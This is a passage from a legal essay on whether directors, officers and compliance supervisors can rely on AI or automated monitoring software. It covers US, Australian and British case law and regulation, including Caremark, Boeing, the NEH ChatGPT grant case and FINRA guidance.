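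A director today could ask an AI model to check draft accounts for inconsistencies, and the model might well have found those in Centro's accounts. But a director who read only the model's summary before approving the accounts would not have done the reading that Middleton required. His reasoning is strongest where a statute names the approver, as it does for accounts, and weaker where an employer's own procedures call for a signature, because the employer can change them.

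### When reliance is a defence

Courts in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, have traditionally been more lenient with directors. In the 1950s employees of Allis-Chalmers, a maker of electrical equipment, conspired with competitors to fix prices and rig bids. The company and four employees pleaded guilty. Shareholders then sued the directors on the company's behalf, arguing that they should have had a system for detecting such conduct even though they had no reason to suspect it.

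In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers Mfg. Co.*, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected the claim. Justice Wolcott (1963) held that directors may rely on the honesty of subordinates until something arouses suspicion, and that before then they have no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage". Allis-Chalmers had more than 30,000 employees, and its board could not know them all or set the price of each product. Wolcott also thought it wrong to make directors assume that every employee was a potential lawbreaker. These directors had acted promptly once a federal investigation gave them grounds for suspicion.

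Like Park, the directors had received a kind of warning. In 1937 the company had accepted two orders from the Federal Trade Commission against fixing prices. But only three of the directors knew about the orders, and each had satisfied himself that the company had done nothing wrong and had accepted them only to avoid the cost of a fight. Wolcott therefore called the orders "notice of nothing". Park's warning was less than two years old, was addressed to him, and concerned people still in charge.

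The legal setting matters at least as much as the warnings. Park was prosecuted under a statute that protects the public from dangerous food, while the Allis-Chalmers directors were sued for the company's losses. Trusting subordinates could therefore protect a director in a shareholder suit without being a defense to a criminal charge.

Wolcott's argument from size is also weaker now, because a company can scan every invoice for a modest fee, whereas his "espionage" would have required informers or inspectors. Delaware courts have narrowed his rule since *Caremark* (1996), under which boards should try to set up a reporting system. The part of the rule that lets directors trust honest reports from their staff remains influential. An Australian judge cited *Graham* in 1992 for the point that a non-executive director need not act as an auditor to find out whether managers are lying, although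 an appeal court later questioned how broadly the judge had allowed directors to rely on management.

In *Healey*, Middleton repeated a list from an earlier Australian case of factors that make reliance reasonable. They include whether the task is suitable for delegation, whether anything has given the director reason to inquire, how risky the matter is and what checks the director has made. These factors apply to software with little difficulty. Another is whether the director honestly believes that the delegate is trustworthy and competent. Software can't be honest or dishonest, but a director can ask for its test results, which are better evidence of competence than most managers could offer about themselves.

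### Can software be a "person" under section 141(e)?

Wolcott relied on a statute as well as on earlier cases. Under the provision, now section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, on information from its officers, employees and board committees, or on information from "any other person". In the last case, the director must reasonably believe that the subject is within that person's professional or expert competence, and the company must have selected the person "with reasonable care".

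Software is very unlikely to qualify as a person. Delaware's general definition covers individuals and organisations such as companies and partnerships, and a program is neither. The phrase "professional or expert competence" also suggests someone like a lawyer, a banker or an engineer. No Delaware court appears to have decided the point. A judge could try to stretch the language, but it would be simpler for the legislature to amend it.

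Directors may not need to stretch the statute to cover software, because a board usually receives software's output through people. If a compliance officer uses a monitoring tool and reports the results to the board, the directors are relying on an officer. If the vendor certifies that the tool works, they are relying on a company, which counts as a person, and can ask whether their own company chose that vendor with reasonable care. A stored log of alerts might count as a record of the corporation. The hard case is a director who puts a question directly to an AI model and acts on the answer. The answer doesn't come from an officer or expert, and calling it a corporate record because someone saved the file would make the statute's other conditions nearly pointless.

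Even when the section applies, it protects directors only when they rely on what the report contains. Suppose a compliance officer truthfully tells the board that the software raised no alerts last quarter. Directors can rely on that statement, but if they conclude that there was no misconduct, they are drawing their own inference, and its strength depends on the software's coverage, data and threshold. A board that wants protection for that inference should ask a competent person to report on how much the software misses.

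The section also requires good faith, so it would not help a director who knew the reports were unreliable. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court listed several ways for shareholders to defeat the defence, including proof that the directors did not rely on the expert or that the company chose the expert carelessly. The section covers directors but not other officers. It deals with directors' duties to the company and its shareholders, and gives no immunity from a bank regulator or a food inspector.

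### Whose act is the machine's output?

An overseer who relies on a machine can go further and argue that the machine made the decision and nobody else is responsible for it. A US court rejected a version of this argument in May 2026, in a case about the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history and literature. In April 2025 the government had ended more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million.

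President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). NEH staff rated how closely grants made under President Biden were connected with DEI and related subjects. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending, then took over. Neither had experience administering grants.

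Fox wanted to find more grants to end among those the staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt told the model to begin with yes or no and give an explanation in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it. He and Cavanaugh never read the grant applications.

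The words "at all" set a very low threshold, and many of the results were strange. ChatGPT linked DEI to a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses and to a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a project that brought together veterans and others in West Texas to discuss books about war.

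Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into the lists of grants to end. He sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, who did not know that a chatbot had written the explanations. McDonald appeared to be the approver but had no real power to refuse. He asked DOGE to spare grants where the explanation showed no link to DEI, but conceded in the same email that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then drafted the termination notices, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from addresses outside the agency.

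Grant recipients and scholarly associations sued, and Judge McMahon ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. The government had suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. According to *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, McMahon compared this argument to a comedy character's excuse that "the devil made me do it".

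She states the principle most fully in the equal protection part of the opinion, at pages 123 and 124. She held that the government could not treat ChatGPT as an independent actor that had come between it and the harm. Once officials adopt a model's classifications as part of an official action, she wrote, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". The officials had pasted ChatGPT's answers into their lists and used the lists to choose which grants to end. They had also done nothing to make sure that ChatGPT's definition of DEI would not discriminate by race.

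The absence of human review made the case easier. Sidley reports that McMahon found no example of an official reading one of ChatGPT's explanations, disagreeing with it and choosing differently. Better review might have prevented some of the discrimination, but the principle would still apply, because an official who read an explanation carefully and then used it would have adopted it even more clearly.

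McMahon also ruled that DOGE had no legal authority to make the decisions. Congress had given the power over grants to the agency's chairperson and specified how it could be shared. The agency's advisory council could let the chairperson decide alone only on applications for $30,000 or less, and had to review those decisions afterwards. This restriction is stronger than the one in *Woodland*. Essex could give the swimming lessons to a contractor so long as it accepted liability, but the NEH could not give this decision to DOGE at all, even if DOGE had used human experts instead of a chatbot.

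The court permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations. The plaintiffs had sued the officials in their official capacities, so no official had to pay personally. Middle Tennessee State University's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, an encyclopedia entry from June 30, 2026, notes that the agency had begun to restore the grants, and mentions no appeal. The decision comes from a trial court, so it does not bind other judges, and a higher court could still rule differently in this case or a later one.

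### From a wrong answer to a missed case

McMahon limited her statement to constitutional purposes, and constitutional rights mostly restrain governments, not companies. A small Canadian case suggests that the same excuse will also fail for private businesses. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said that customers could claim the reduction after buying a ticket. Moffatt bought tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

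In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning is ordinary negligence law and would be easy for another court to follow.

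In both cases the machine produced something harmful, a false label or a false promise. Monitoring software that misses misconduct produces nothing that anyone reads. One could argue that the principle still applies, because a score below the threshold is also a classification, and a bank acts on it by letting the payment through. ChatGPT's "no" answers also had effects in the NEH case, since a "no" marked a grant as having nothing to do with DEI.

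However, treating the score as the bank's own act does not settle whether the bank is liable. McMahon had to decide whose classification it was because the classification itself was discriminatory, whereas a low score on a fraudulent payment is only a mistake. Under strict liability, that mistake may be enough to make the bank liable, even without a rule about adopted output. Under negligence, the rule prevents the overseer from blaming the software, but someone must still show that a competent overseer would have set it up or checked it differently.

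The rule also doesn't protect the company that made the software. In *Mobley v Workday*, a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to pursue a discrimination claim against the vendor of a screening tool. An overseer and another party can both be responsible for the same output.

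## Boards and company officers

When automated review misses misconduct and a company pays a large penalty, its shareholders may try to recover the money from the directors and officers. In Delaware they can allege a breach of the duty of oversight, which requires directors and officers to set up a system for reporting misconduct and to respond to what it shows. Shareholders seldom win, because they have to prove bad faith. In Australia, the test is whether the director or officer took reasonable care.

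### Two ways to breach the duty

Shareholders of Caremark International, a health-care company, sued its directors over claims that employees had paid for referrals of Medicare and Medicaid patients, which federal law forbids. In 1996 Chancellor Allen of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, approved a settlement and narrowed *Graham*, the 1963 decision in favour of Allis-Chalmers' directors. He agreed that boards may trust employees they have no reason to suspect, but he thought they should also make sure that the company has a reporting system that will bring them the information they need in good time.

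Allen made it hard to hold directors liable for falling short of this. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show the required bad faith, and he called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". He thought a demanding test probably benefited shareholders, because it made qualified people more willing to join boards.

Ten years later, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted his standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and set out two ways directors can breach the duty. In an information-systems claim, shareholders allege that the directors never tried to set up a reporting system. In a red-flags claim, they allege that the directors had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, usually by ignoring its warnings. Both claims require proof that the directors knew they were not doing their duty.

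Delaware law requires proof of bad faith because it lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith, which counts as disloyalty. Delaware judges define even gross negligence as close to recklessness, and they treat bad faith as worse than that. A director could therefore be reckless by a bank regulator's standards and still owe shareholders no damages.

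Shareholders also face a procedural obstacle because the claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. Shareholders who want to sue without asking the board must show that most of its members could not decide impartially, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. Judges often settle that question from the written complaint and the company's documents, before any director has testified.

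### The bank whose monitoring failed

Of the Delaware cases, *Stone* most resembles a failure of automated review to catch misconduct. AmSouth was a bank with about 600 branches in the southeastern United States. Louis Hamric, a lawyer, and Victor Nance, an investment adviser, were running a Ponzi scheme, which pays investors with other investors' money. In August 2000 they asked a Tennessee branch to open accounts for people who they said were investing in medical clinics overseas. Nance had misled more than forty clients into buying notes that promised high interest. The branch paid the investors each month from Hamric's cheques until March 2002, when the payments stopped and the scheme came to light.

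At least one AmSouth employee had suspected Hamric in 2000, but the bank did not file suspicious activity reports in time. In 2004 it paid a $40 million fine and $10 million in civil penalties. FinCEN found that the bank's anti-money-laundering programme "lacked adequate board and management oversight" and that reporting to management was seriously deficient. AmSouth neither admitted nor denied these findings.

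Two shareholders, William and Sandra Stone, then sued 15 current and former directors. They conceded that no red flags had reached the board, so they could argue only that the directors had never set up a proper system. A report by the accounting firm KPMG defeated that argument. It described an officer in charge of money-laundering compliance since 1998, a department of 19 people, a security department under a former Secret Service agent, and a committee that oversaw suspicious activity. The compliance officer briefed the board every year, and the board's audit committee reviewed the programme every quarter.

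Justice Holland concluded that the directors had set up a reasonable reporting system and relied on its reports, so they were not liable for the employees' failure to pass on what they knew. He accused the shareholders of trying "to equate a bad outcome with bad faith", and the court upheld the dismissal of their suit.

The directors could avoid liability without having a good system, and they paid nothing although the bank paid $50 million. KPMG had rated parts of the system anywhere from low to high for compliance, in a report it wrote only because regulators ordered a review. FinCEN was judging whether the oversight was adequate, while Holland was judging whether the directors had honestly tried, so both could be right about the same programme.

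AmSouth's employees missed the scheme, but Holland's reasoning would also apply if software had given Hamric's accounts a low risk score. The directors would still have had their committee and annual briefing, and they would still have received no warning that anything was wrong.

### No system for the main risk

The ice-cream maker Blue Bell Creameries had a deadly listeria outbreak. Its managers had received positive tests for the bacteria, but the results did not reach the board, which had no food safety committee and no regular procedure for hearing about food safety. The Court of Chancery dismissed a shareholder's suit because, as JD Supra recounts, the directors received reports on the company's operations from managers and outsiders.

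In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court reinstated the suit. Blue Bell had followed some food-safety regulations, but that did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety. The judges called such compliance a "mundane reality" for a company in a regulated industry, according to Justia's *Products Liability Opinion Summaries*. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) stresses that the missing system concerned a "mission critical" subject. Food safety is critical for an ice-cream company because poisoning its customers could destroy the business.

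Boeing's directors faced both kinds of claim after two 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In 2021 Vice Chancellor Zurn let most of the case against them proceed. According to The D&O Diary (2021), she found shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no proper way of overseeing safety before the first crash, in October 2018, and ignored red flags between that crash and the second, in March 2019. She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The directors' case settled for $237.5 million, paid to the company, and Boeing agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety.

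Neither decision established that a director had acted in bad faith, because on a motion to dismiss both judges had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true. But surviving that motion gives shareholders considerable bargaining power, as Boeing's settlement suggests.

### Officers

David Fairhurst ran human resources at McDonald's from 2015 to 2019. Shareholders alleged that he let a culture of sexual harassment develop, that his department ignored complaints, and that he harassed employees himself. Workers had twice filed coordinated complaints with the federal employment commission, followed by a walkout in 30 cities and a one-day strike in ten.

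In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss an oversight claim against an officer. He held that officers owe the same duty of oversight as directors, generally within their own areas of responsibility. They must make a good-faith effort to set up reporting, look for red flags, and either deal with them or report them upwards. An officer with credible information that the company is breaking the law cannot ignore it because it falls outside their area, though they are liable only if they acted in bad faith.

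This duty matters especially for automated review, because the officer who runs the software will usually learn of its failures long before the board does. A head of compliance who learns that the software has stopped receiving records of a type of payment and knowingly keeps that from the board would be an obvious defendant.

Five weeks later, however, Laster dismissed the shareholders' claims against McDonald's directors. The directors therefore no longer faced liability, and the shareholders had no other ground for arguing that the board could not decide impartially whether to sue Fairhurst. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* (2023) ended the case. Simpson Thacher (2023), a law firm, thought the dismissal raised questions about how much weight the earlier ruling on officers would carry.

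If an officer hides the software's failures from the board, the directors are innocent and can decide impartially whether the company should sue. Shareholders therefore have to leave that decision to them, even though the board may prefer to let the officer resign quietly.

Judges have continued to allow claims against officers. Bonadurer, a lawyer at Jenner & Block, reports that in September 2025 the court refused to dismiss most of the claims that former directors and officers of Teligent, a drug company, had failed to set up and maintain systems for overseeing compliance with drug regulation. Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) describes a similar result in a case involving eXp World Holdings, where the alleged failure was ignoring clear warnings of sexual misconduct.

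### The Meta trial and the Boeing door plug

A shareholder suit against Meta's directors and officers went to trial on July 16, 2025. The shareholders wanted $8 billion over the company's handling of Facebook users' privacy. Yehonatan Shiman, writing in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* series, thinks it was perhaps the first trial of such a claim against a public company's directors in Delaware's history. The parties settled on the second day, so the judge never decided whether anyone had acted in bad faith.

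Boeing's directors were soon back in court. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. The plane landed safely, but eight people had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and never put the bolts back. They did not record the removal, and nobody inspected the plug after it was closed.

Three pension funds sued 25 current and former Boeing directors and officers. This time the board had received plenty of reports. It discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The funds devoted 95 pages of their complaint to these reports and argued that nearly all of them were red flags.

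Zurn dismissed the suit in August 2026. She wrote in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026) that the funds' theory risked turning thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". A red flag has to warn of illegal conduct or other serious harm to the company and resemble what later went wrong. Many of the reports concerned ordinary business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce. Others concerned problems the funds had not connected with the missing bolts, such as debris left inside aircraft.

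Zurn's treatment of false certification is more debatable. Boeing's employees sometimes stamped a manufacturing step as complete when it was not. A 2023 report said the rate of such errors had been steady since 2021 and that the company's efforts had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Arguably, a board should step in when two years of work have failed to fix a legal compliance problem. Zurn called such reports "yellow flags". She saw a risk that managers were still addressing through training and better tools, and she found no sign that the board had to act.

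*Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) notes that the dismissal was with prejudice, so the funds cannot file the same claims again. A separate federal suit over what Boeing told investors was still pending. Ervine (2026) concludes in *Duty of Oversight* that a well-documented board process may discourage shareholders' lawyers from suing at all.

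### What this means for monitoring software

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026. None appears to have done so since. The nearest case concerned a telecommunications company whose parent allegedly planned to pool customer data to train AI. Law360 (2024) reports that the judge dismissed the case because the shareholder had not shown that the board was unable to decide impartially. Applying the oversight duty to monitoring software therefore still means inferring from cases about banks, ice cream and aircraft.

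Suppose first that nobody on the board understands the software. Allen said that directors need not have detailed information about every part of the business, so they presumably need not know how a scoring model works. AmSouth's directors relied on a compliance officer to explain the programme, and a board could do the same with software. Even the "capability gap" among those governing Starling, whose screening missed almost everyone on the sanctions list, looks more like incompetence than bad faith.

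The directors would face a greater risk of liability if nobody reported to them at all. If a bank buys good monitoring software but leaves it to the compliance staff, and its board never discusses money laundering, the board has no reporting system for one of the bank's main legal risks. Blue Bell's board likewise had no reporting system for food safety, although the company's managers were testing for listeria.

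If the board hears about the software regularly but nobody re-tests it, directors who never thought to ask for a test have been careless, but that is not enough to make them liable. Their position would be worse if they had learned of a fault and done nothing. Regulators told one US broker-dealer in 2018 that its automated monitoring was faulty, and the firm did not fix it. If directors knew of such an order and did nothing for years, shareholders could argue that they had consciously failed to oversee the system. Trying to fix the fault would help the directors even if the repair failed, because Delaware judges generally do not infer bad faith from an unsuccessful attempt.

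Directors have an even better defence when a tool filters out the red flags, because they cannot ignore a warning they never received. The lower court in *Stone* said that information "was not reaching the board because of ineffective internal controls", and this helped the directors. Software that is worse at detecting misconduct is therefore likely to leave directors knowing less, which makes them safer from this kind of suit.

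*Stone* partly answers this problem because it covers directors who consciously fail to monitor a system and so prevent themselves from learning about risks. A board that approved a higher alert threshold because it wanted to know about fewer violations would fit that description, but one that did so because the compliance staff were overwhelmed would probably have a defence. Shareholders would need minutes, emails or a witness to show which reason the board had.

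### Does AI change only the evidence?

In *Algorithmic Oversight*, a summary of his 2026 paper, Pierluigi Matera, who teaches corporate law, argues that AI leaves Delaware's standard as it was but changes how directors prove their good faith. He starts from the fact that software now helps determine which risks a board hears about. He accepts that a missed case does not by itself show bad faith, but he thinks directors should watch for "second-order red flags", meaning signs that the monitoring itself has gone wrong.

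Warning signs include model drift, where a model becomes less accurate as conditions move away from those it was built for; an alert rate that stays strangely constant; and a mismatch between the software's results and what regulators or whistleblowers are reporting. If directors see such signs and keep relying on the software without question, a court might infer that they consciously disregarded the problem. *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a longer version of this argument on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, says that directors can show good faith through records of board discussions, validation and regular reviews.

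The idea of a second-order red flag makes sense. Starling's seven months without an alert would have been a good one if someone had told the board about them and explained what they meant. But the case law supports the idea less than Matera suggests. AmSouth's directors won in *Stone*, and the shareholders conceded that there were no red flags, yet Matera says that liability in the case depended on a failure to respond to repeated violations. The 2021 Boeing decision supports the idea better, although it concerned warnings about aircraft safety, not about a faulty monitoring system.

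The 2026 Boeing decision, issued five months after the longer version of his argument, makes second-order red flags harder to use. Zurn distinguished legal risks from business risks, and a report of model drift could be either. US banks have a legal duty to maintain an anti-money-laundering programme, so a report that the software no longer works may itself be a sign of a violation. Most companies have no comparable legal duty to scan expense claims for fraud. Delaware judges have treated how much a company spends to prevent crimes against itself as a business decision, unless a statute or regulation requires otherwise. The same drift report might therefore be a red flag at a bank but a yellow flag at a furniture maker.

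A shareholder would also have to connect the warning to the loss. Suppose a board learns that its company's software is missing fraud by suppliers and does nothing, and the company then pays a penalty for bribery that the same software missed. The directors would argue that the warning concerned a different kind of misconduct. The shareholder could answer that the same defect caused both failures, but would need evidence.

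Matera predicts that the standard will stay the same, but Delaware's history gives some reason for doubt. Allen asked more of boards than *Graham* had, while presenting this as a narrow reading of that case. Judges could similarly come to expect a reasonable system to include regular tests of any software it depends on, and still say they are applying *Caremark*. MoFo's *Red Flags Everywhere!*, a law firm's guide for directors, already advises boards to use audits or independent assessments to check that controls on high-risk AI work in practice.

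Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) argues that AI regulation is so patchy that directors have no minimum standard they can meet and feel safe. That is true of many companies but less so of banks, whose examiners already expect them to validate monitoring software and test its thresholds. After the latest Boeing decision, directors who make an honest effort also have less reason to worry about exactly where the minimum lies.

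Matera's argument about evidence is stronger. Software can record every score, alert and threshold change, and he acknowledges that these records could help either side. The pension funds suing Boeing obtained its internal board papers before filing, and those papers largely defeated their claims. A log showing that the alert rate fell by half after a board-approved change, with no discussion of why, would help directors much less.

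### Australia's standard of reasonable care

Section 180(1) of Australia's Corporations Act requires directors and officers to use the care and diligence that a reasonable person would use in the same office, in a company in the same circumstances. They can breach this duty without acting in bad faith. The court applied the duty to the approval of accounts in *Healey* and, in 2026, to an entire board's handling of money-laundering risk.

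The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the companies regulator, sued eleven directors and executives of Star Entertainment, which ran casinos. According to Mallesons' *Section 180 in action*, the case concerned Star's dealings with junket operators (businesses that bring in wealthy gamblers), particularly Suncity, the largest. It also concerned the use of China UnionPay bank cards to pay for gambling and what Star told its bank about those payments.

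The Star's chief financial officer and chief casino officer admitted breaches. On March 5, 2026, Justice Lee ruled on the other defendants in *ASIC v Bekier*. Hanrahan (2026), in *ASIC and The Star*, reports that ASIC proved four of its seven claims against Matthias Bekier, the former chief executive, and all three against Paula Martin, the former general counsel. ASIC lost against all seven non-executive directors.

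Lee said that courts should judge directors by "the snapshot of knowledge and perspective then available", according to The Nightly's *Court rules former Star Casino CEO Matt Bekier broke law*. The executives had more of that knowledge. In his later penalty decision, he called Martin "one of the principal custodians of information" about several risks, which she should have raised with the board, as AICD's *Star Entertainment Group* recounts. He fined Bekier A$700,000 and disqualified him from managing companies for six years. He fined Martin A$400,000 and disqualified her for seven years, Clayton Utz reports.

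So a negligence standard does not make every director liable when a company's controls fail. Star's non-executive directors could rely on management, though LSJ, the journal of the New South Wales Law Society, cautions that directors can do so only until obvious red flags require them to ask harder questions. Seah and Marazita, in *ASIC v Bekier (Liability Judgment) [2026] FCA 196*, add that information overload is no excuse. A Delaware court might well have reached the same result for Star's non-executive directors.

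The difference is greater for executives, and for boards that saw a warning but responded weakly. An Australian court could find an executive negligent for never re-testing monitoring software, even if the executive sincerely believed it worked. ASIC can also bring the case itself, without having to show that the company's board cannot decide impartially.

Osier's chief executive would probably fare worse in Australia than in Delaware. He turned down a test of the monitoring tool and dismissed the bookkeeper's warning. A reasonable chief executive would have had someone call the supplier. In Delaware, shareholders would have to prove that he knew he was neglecting his duty, and his reply to the bookkeeper suggests that he trusted the software.

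## Named supervisors and compliance officers in finance

Shareholders in Delaware have to prove bad faith to recover money from a director. Financial regulators often have an easier task, because their rules assign oversight to particular people in advance and usually require those people to act reasonably. When automated review misses misconduct at a bank or brokerage, the regulator may be able to look up who was responsible for oversight.

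### The American duty to supervise

Section 15(b)(4)(E) of the Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC punish brokerage firms, and people who work for them, for poor supervision. The SEC must show that someone under the supervisor broke securities law and that the supervisor "failed reasonably to supervise" that person with a view to preventing such violations (statute quoted by the law firm Paul Hastings). A broker's violation alone therefore does not make the supervisor liable.

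The statute also provides a defence with three conditions:

1. The firm had procedures, and a system for applying them, that "would reasonably be expected to prevent and detect" the violation as far as practicable.
2. The supervisor reasonably carried out the duties that those procedures imposed.
3. The supervisor had no reasonable cause to believe that people were not following the procedures.

A 1993 SEC speech calls this an "affirmative defense", which normally means the person relying on it has to prove it. Supervisors who cannot meet all three conditions may still argue that they acted reasonably.

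Suppose a brokerage uses an AI model to read its brokers' messages. Without telling the firm, one broker messages clients and persuades them to invest in a friend's company. The model scores the messages too low to raise an alert, and the SEC later charges the broker's supervisor.

The first condition would depend on whether the firm had good grounds to expect the model to catch such messages. Useful evidence would include a test on messages from past cases, but not a vendor's brochure. If the firm's procedures required the supervisor to read every alert and 50 other randomly chosen messages a week, a supervisor who skipped the random sample would probably fail the second condition and lose the defence, even if the sample was unlikely to have included the broker's messages.

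The third condition is harder to apply, because it concerns people who ignore procedures, not software that has stopped working. But a supervisor who saw that the model had raised no alerts at a large branch for months could hardly keep claiming that the system could be expected to detect violations. No published decision appears to have applied the defence to an AI monitor, so all of this is inference.

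A firm can break two other American rules even if no one has cheated. Rule 3110 of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, requires each firm to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance, with written procedures and a qualified supervisor for every registered employee. Regulation 166.3 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and swaps, requires the firms and supervisors it registers to "diligently supervise" their staff's handling of accounts and other business. A firm could break either rule by relying on monitoring software that does not work.

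### What FINRA says about AI in supervision

*GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, states that FINRA's rules are meant to be technologically neutral and apply to AI as they do to any other tool. If a firm uses generative AI in its supervisory system, its procedures "may consider" the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy. FINRA also suggests testing the model, logging its output, recording which version was used, and having people check its work regularly.

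"May consider" only makes a suggestion, so a firm would not break a rule just by ignoring it. But the firm would still have to show that its system was reasonably designed, which would be difficult if it had never checked the model's accuracy. Buying the model from a vendor makes little difference. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that FINRA expects the supervisory system to cover all outsourced activities and firms to investigate important vendors before and after hiring them.

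FINRA published its next report on December 7, 2026. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), a quarter of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. FINRA is worried about AI agents that complete tasks with little or no human checking. It suggests giving these agents narrow access to the firm's systems, keeping them out of trading and payments, logging what they do in detail, and making clear who can shut them down.

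Those precautions limit the damage an agent can do by acting. They would help less with a monitoring agent that reads every message but misses a fraud. The earlier advice about testing is more useful for that problem.

### Who counts as a supervisor

A broker's line manager is clearly a supervisor, but compliance officers and lawyers often advise on problem employees they cannot dismiss. In a 1992 report on the bond dealer Salomon Brothers, the SEC said that these advisers become supervisors if they have enough responsibility, ability or authority to affect the employee's conduct.

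In 2009, the SEC charged Theodore Urban, general counsel of the brokerage Ferris, Baker Watts, with failing to supervise a broker named Stephen Glantz. An administrative law judge treated Urban as Glantz's supervisor but found that he had acted reasonably. The commissioners then split evenly and dismissed the case, which left unsettled who counts as a supervisor. Kelley Drye's *Doing the Right Thing Finally Pays Off for General Counsel of Broker-Dealer* explains that the dismissal left the judge's decision "of no effect", to the relief of lawyers and compliance staff who had found its definition of a supervisor alarmingly broad.

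The person who sets the threshold for a message-scanning tool clearly affects which brokers get caught, but has no direct power over them. Under the 1992 test, that person would be at greater risk if they also decided what to do about the brokers the tool flagged.

Compliance officers can be liable without being supervisors. In a 2015 SEC initial decision, a judge found that Thomas Delaney, the chief compliance officer of Penson Financial Services, was a cause of the firm's violations of short-selling rules and ordered him to pay $20,000. The judge cleared Charles Yancey, Penson's chief executive, of failing to supervise Delaney and another employee.

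### The British regime

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began to apply to British banks in March 2016, makes it clearer who is responsible. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how these responsibilities fit together. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator starts with the manager whose statement covers that part of the business. Unlike the disqualification provision used after Barings collapsed, the regime applies whether or not the firm has become insolvent.

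A senior manager must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the business they are responsible for complies with regulatory requirements. A separate statutory duty, the duty of responsibility, applies when the firm has broken a rule. The manager is then guilty of misconduct if they did not take the steps that a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach.

Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken those steps. Banks and their staff objected, and in 2016 Parliament dropped that requirement before it had applied to anyone and introduced the duty of responsibility instead. The regulator must now prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the relevant activity, and that the manager's steps fell short. A British senior manager is therefore better placed than an American supervisor relying on the statutory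 defence, who must prove that it applies. In practice the difference may be small, since both will need records to show what they did.

### Carlos Abarca and the supplier's letter

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer platform over the weekend of April 20–22, 2018. The data transferred successfully, but many customers could not use online, mobile or telephone banking. The problems affected 1.9 million people, and TSB took until December to resolve them all.

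The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness, fined TSB and later its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca. An executive who tells a board that new monitoring software works is doing what Abarca did, although the platform in his case was not a monitoring tool.

SABIS, a technology company in the same group as TSB, built the platform and was to run it. Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish arm before he joined TSB. SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors, and TSB had no direct contracts with them.

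Abarca helped write a report in October 2017 on the few services that TSB had already moved. It found several problems, some caused by defects that testing had missed. On April 5, 2018, SABIS wrote to him that some tests were unfinished but that it expected no cause for concern, and that three of its four most important suppliers had confirmed they were ready. TSB had not seen those confirmations, and all but one of the four that SABIS eventually collected mentioned unfinished tasks or tests. The PRA's notice describes the confirmations as, to some extent, "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation".

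On April 17 Abarca told the board in writing that SABIS was prepared, and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board papers recommending the move ran to 972 pages but did not include SABIS's letter.

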